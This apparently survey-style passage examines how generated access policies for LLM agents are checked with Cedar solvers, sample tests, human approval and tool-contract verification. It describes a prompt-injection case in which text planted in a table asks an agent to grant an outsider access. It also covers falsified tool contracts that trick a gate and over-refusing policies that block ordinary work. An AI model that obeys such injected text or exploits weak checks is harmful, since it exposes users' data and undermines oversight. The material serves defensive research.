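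Like language models, people are inconsistent, and nobody has a formal bound on an administrator's error rate. But an administrator usually writes one policy for many tasks, so colleagues can review it and correct it after a failure. A generator writes a new policy for each request, often within seconds or minutes, and the agent may be the only one to read it. Tiffany and colleagues present protection without people "writing or auditing policies" as an advantage. This is convenient, but it also means that nobody sees the ten bad policies among the 200. Many users also share the same model and therefore its mistakes, whereas two administrators will usually make different ones.

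Alice can also say what she meant, which neither the model nor the administrator can do. If the system asks her whether it may answer the client, her reply settles that question. But it doesn't specify what the agent may do in every state it might reach, and Alice can't speak for Bob.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Another objection is that computer security has always relied on conditional guarantees. Sistla and colleagues' proofs assume correct labels, and MiniScope's guarantee assumes sensible approvals. Sapien's results against a hijacked agent suggest that a generated policy with strict enforcement can still prevent much harm.

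*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names three advantages of explicit policies: people can trace a decision to a stated rule, analyse a policy beyond testing it against known attacks, and tighten it without losing any existing protection. A model that judges each call directly offers none of these in the same way. These advantages are compatible with the no-contract argument, which rules out the stronger claim that an agent will have only the permissions its task needs because a model wrote the policy and a monitor enforced it. Strict enforcement can make that claim look better supported than it is.

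The third advantage also offers a way to limit what a bad policy can do. Suppose Alice's company writes a fixed rule that the agent may never email anyone outside `work.com`, and the monitor runs a call only if both the fixed rule and the generated policy permit it. If F is the set of calls that the fixed rule allows, the agent is confined to F ∩ A(G(t), h). This set always lies within F, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the generator. The monitor will stop a message to Eve even if the generator has written the faulty recipient pattern. But the fixed rule also blocks every email to a client, so the company can use it only if none of Alice's tasks require one.

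## Checking a generated policy with solvers, tests and people

Besides enforcing its fixed rule on every call, Alice's company can compare each generated policy with the rule before the agent starts. The comparison covers all possible calls at once and shows the generator what to fix. The company can also run sample calls through the policy or ask a person to approve it. All of these checks judge the policy against a standard that can be wrong too.

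### Comparing two policies with a solver

Progent's solver compares a policy with its earlier version, but the same method works for any two policies in a language that a program can translate into logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed Cedar, its open-source authorisation language, with such analysis in mind. Cedar's `permit` and `forbid` rules combine as Progent's do, so a request is allowed only if it matches a `permit` rule and no `forbid` rule.

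Suppose a generator writes this policy, P, for sending replies to Alice's urgent work email:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.input.recipient like "*@work.com" };
```

The `*` stands for any run of characters. Cedar's `like` has to match the whole value, so P refuses `eve@work.community`, which Conseca's pattern accepted. The company lets agents write to individual colleagues but not to the mailing list `all@work.com`. It expresses this limit as another Cedar policy, C:

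```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.input.recipient like "*@work.com" }
unless { context.input.recipient == "all@work.com" };
```

P stays within C if there is no request that P permits and C refuses. Writing r for the recipient, the solver looks for a value that makes this formula true:

(r like "\*@work.com") ∧ ¬(r like "\*@work.com" ∧ r ≠ "all@work.com")

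The only such value is `all@work.com`, and the solver returns it as a counterexample. The generator then writes a narrower policy, P′, which permits mail only to `manager@work.com` and `bob@work.com`. Both addresses satisfy C, so the new formula has no solution. This proves that P′ permits no email outside the company's limit, whatever text the agent supplies as the recipient. The solver can prove in the same way that P′ never permits deletion, because no permit rule mentions deletion.

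A policy that refused everything would also pass these checks. To catch under-permission, the company needs a lower limit on what the policy permits, such as a policy F that permits replies to the manager. The solver searches for a request that F permits and P′ refuses, and finds none. But if Carol in accounts sends Alice an urgent question, P′ blocks the reply, and this check doesn't detect the problem because F doesn't cover replies to Carol.

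The proof also assumes that the software enforcing the policy follows Cedar's formal definition. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) explains that this definition is a model in Lean, while the engine that makes the decisions is hand-written Rust. Random tests check that the two agree, but no one has proved that they do. This gap seems small compared with the problem of choosing C and F.

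### From ordinary language to Cedar

AgentCore, the platform AWS sells for running agents, lets an administrator describe in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. A language model then translates the description into Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), this translation service left preview in March 2026.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how the company checks a generated policy. A program uses the tools' descriptions to build a schema, which lists the available tools and their arguments. Cedar rejects any policy that refers to something outside the schema. A solver then looks for rules that permit everything or nothing. For example, a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" permits nothing. When the administrator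 attaches the policy to the agent's tools, the service also looks for conflicts across the whole set of rules.

The solver can catch changes that people misread. In one AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception to apply only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but the exception now applies less often, so an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount it would not have received under the old rule. The solver reports that the new rule is more permissive.

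AWS writes that these checks significantly improve the accuracy of translation, but gives no figure. The checks are also the same for every policy, and the solver does not receive the administrator's English description as input. P would pass all of them even if the task required only one recipient, because it permits some emails and refuses others.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, build separate limits for each set of requirements. A model translates each sentence into a small Cedar condition, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects it next to the original sentence. If the text lists some people who have access without making clear that the list is complete, the system asks the reviewer. A program then combines the approved conditions into a floor L, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling U, the most that it may allow.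 The model writes a policy P, and the solver checks for each kind of request that:

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

If the check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with a counterexample, and tries again.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 cases. For each case, a program compiled a structured specification into a reference policy, and a model rewrote the specification as prose. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases. When the same model wrote the policy directly, it matched the reference in 132. Three AutoCedar runs didn't finish.

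The remaining 19 policies passed every solver check but were wrong because the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of them the floor required access that the reference denied, and in three the ceiling excluded access that the reference allowed (one had both faults). About one in ten of the policies that passed was therefore wrong, usually because it allowed too much access. Real tasks would probably be harder. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that their prose is more explicit than real requirements documents, and Alice's request is vaguer than most such documents.

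Some mistakes are made in the schema, before any rule is written. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download tracks from their album. If the schema only records that a user has the role "band member", members of every other band can download the album too. The schema has to record which band made the album and who belongs to that band. No later check can detect the mistake, because the floors, the ceilings and the policy all use the same schema.

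Other policy languages have the same problem. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates instructions into Datalog, a logic language, and warns that the translation has no formal guarantee. It proposes checking that every written requirement has at least one corresponding rule. This check would find an omitted requirement but not a mistranslated one, because the mistranslated requirement would still have a rule.

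### Testing with sample calls

A test consists of a call and the answer that the policy should give. Here are five for Alice's request.

| Call | Expected | P | P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the manager with the new date | allow | allow | allow |
| Reply to Carol's urgent question | allow | allow | refuse |
| Send mail to `all@work.com` | refuse | allow | refuse |
| Delete Bob's message | refuse | refuse | refuse |
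| Tell the manager about Bob's operation | refuse | allow | allow |

The tests show that P′ blocks the reply to Carol, which the solver missed. They also reveal the disclosure about Bob, which neither policy can prevent without a condition on the message body. But five test calls can't show that a policy handles every other call correctly, and someone has to supply the expected answers. If the model that wrote the policy also writes the tests, it may repeat the same misunderstanding.

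A test set needs calls that should pass as well as calls that should fail. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* replayed recorded runs of a medical-records agent through its generated policy. Among runs that tried to write to a record, the policy blocked all the adversarial ones, but it also blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary ones. A policy that refused all writes would have scored at least as well. The two rules that refused the most calls required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. These refusals may have been correct under the written rules, but a block rate doesn't distinguish correct refusals from excessive ones.

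Vatsa and colleagues' tests included both requests that should be allowed and requests that should be denied. They took 316 requests from requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and health records, and derived the right decisions from another group's annotations.

| Method | Requests the generated schema could express | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCedar | 270 | 268 |
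| Same model, writing the policy directly | 253 | 109 |

Most of the direct method's errors came from the health records, where it decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. Its schema used broad actions and generic resources, which left out distinctions the rules depended on. The totals don't separate requests wrongly allowed from requests wrongly refused, so the 200-case comparison is better evidence about over-permission.

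Another kind of test compares a generated policy with one that experts wrote. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models extract security rules from the design documents of two company applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified for a personnel assistant and 19.4% for a security-monitoring tool. These models are old, and results vary with the system. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) cite 90.1% rule recall for ShieldAgent, but still consider automatically formalising informal intent an open problem.

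### Generating the policy more than once

A developer who has no expected answers can generate several policies for the same request and compare them. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes running the solver comparison in both directions to check whether one policy is strictly more permissive than the other.

If P and P′ came from two runs for Alice, the solver might return a message to Carol. A person would only have to decide whether Alice's agent may write to Carol, which is easier than judging a whole policy. The monitor could also permit only what both policies permit. This can't increase over-permission, but the monitor would then refuse everything that either policy wrongly refuses.

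Runs of the same model can share a mistake, as happened with the clinic's document labels, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem. No published study appears to have measured how often comparing runs reveals errors in policies for individual agent tasks.

### Approving each action

People can apply judgement that nobody has written down, but only if they are attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, showing each one a clearly dangerous command in one prompt per session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated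 reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making its reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time, which suggests that people stop reading them. A system that treats repeated approval as a preference could therefore learn the wrong rule.

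Even an attentive user may not have enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does.

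According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often offer only one alternative to these prompts, a model that reviews actions, and users may have little or no control over that model.

### Approving a policy before the task

Approval in advance requires fewer decisions, and people may make them more carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown. But users may reject a plan because it solves the problem badly rather than because it asks for too much access.

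The best direct comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), is less encouraging. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

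The group with advance rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. They then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran. Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but total supervision time was not reliably lower.

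Yan's per-action group did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because it had only 18 prompts, more than a third of which concerned excessive actions. The advance rules covered broad categories and applied all day, whereas a policy written for one request could settle more cases in advance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that approving such a policy would fail.

No published study seems to test directly whether people can spot an over-broad policy generated for an agent. In the closest test, Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 readers a concrete request and excerpts from two policies. Readers preferred AutoCedar's excerpt in 82 of 98 answers. But choosing between two policies for a known request is easier than finding an unwanted permission in a single policy. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with people reviewing its conditions.

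The rules people write themselves suggest that many would miss such a permission or accept it. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules allowing shell commands without a prompt. It puts the share allowing every command at 5%, and the share with nearly equivalent rules, such as allowing any Python program, at another 43%. Experienced developers also grant too many permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared developers' policies for 789 cloud applications with what the code needed, and found that 99.65% of the granted permissions could be removed.

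An English explanation may make a policy easier to review, but it can be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models could explain policies consistently and still fail to reconstruct equivalent ones. Vatsa and colleagues report reconstruction success rates of 45.8% for models without extended reasoning and 93.7% for models with it. A reviewer who reads only the explanation may therefore approve a different policy from the one the monitor will enforce.

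### A declared purpose in Omnigent

*Permission isn't purpose* (Sinha and Zaharia) describes a design available in Omnigent, an open-source agent system still in alpha. At the start of a session, the user describes its purpose and the agent drafts a policy that can allow a tool, require consent for each use, or deny it. The policy takes effect only after a person approves it.

In the demonstration, a user asks the agent to check the quality of a customer table and post a summary on the team's dashboard. The agent can also grant people access to tables, because other jobs require it. An attacker has planted text in the table asking the agent to give an outside "auditor" access. The agent complied when no purpose had been declared. When a purpose was declared, the policy allowed the agent to read the table, required the user's approval before it posted the summary, and denied the grant.

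The agent can't edit or remove the approved policy. It can propose another, but the new one also needs approval and can't override an existing denial. Injected text therefore can't widen the purpose during the session if the person approved a suitable policy. Sinha and Zaharia report one attack and give no measured success rate.

They also acknowledge that a declared purpose doesn't limit the information that passes through permitted actions. If the summary included customers' private details, the person approving the post would have to notice them.

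### Whether the tools do what their descriptions claim

All these checks depend on knowing what a tool does. Suppose the mail tool accepts several addresses separated by commas. The text `eve@elsewhere.com,bob@work.com` ends in `@work.com`, so the company's limit C accepts it. A policy can then be proved to stay within C and still let the agent email Eve. P′ lists exact addresses, so it would refuse the same text.

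Descriptions can also be false. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) studied a gate that decides which tools an agent can see. The gate reads each tool's declared requirements, effects, risk and necessary authorisation, together called its "contract". The paper found that someone who falsifies a contract can make the gate expose a dangerous tool without persuading the agent of anything. False effects mattered more than false risk labels, because the gate first selects tools that appear to advance the task and only then considers their risk.

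The ContractGuard defence compares the tools' declarations with a trusted copy and checks each tool's actual output against its declared effects. It stopped every modelled attack in a controlled benchmark. The defence depends on the trusted copy being correct, so someone still has to establish what the tools do.

Even accurate tool descriptions need interpretation. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 classify 100 tools by their likely consequences, using only their names, descriptions and inputs. The sample deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. The model matched human annotators on the main type of action for 90.0% of the tools and on the complete set of action types for 69.0%. The annotators read the same descriptions and didn't run the tools, so they would also have missed any hidden behaviour.

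### Which principle each check addresses

| Check | Least privilege | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | compares permissions with stated upper and lower limits | applies only where the rules name the people and the type of information |
| Sample calls | finds both kinds of error, but only for the calls tried | can test a complete message against an expected answer |
| Approval of the policy | lets a person remove a tool or recipient that the task doesn't need | lets a person add a norm that the generator missed |
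| Approval of each action | doesn't reveal permissions that the agent never uses | lets a person read the message before it goes out |
| Check of tool descriptions | finds tools with more power than they declare | finds undeclared recipients or transfers of data |

Solvers are therefore most useful for least privilege, where the limits can refer to tools, addresses and amounts. To check contextual integrity, they would need reliable labels on every message, which Alice's email lacks.

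Approving a policy in advance also works better for least privilege than for contextual integrity, because every unneeded permission is in the policy. To check contextual integrity, Alice would usually have to read the reply itself. A developer could prompt her only for outgoing messages and rely on the policy for everything else, so she would have fewer prompts to read.
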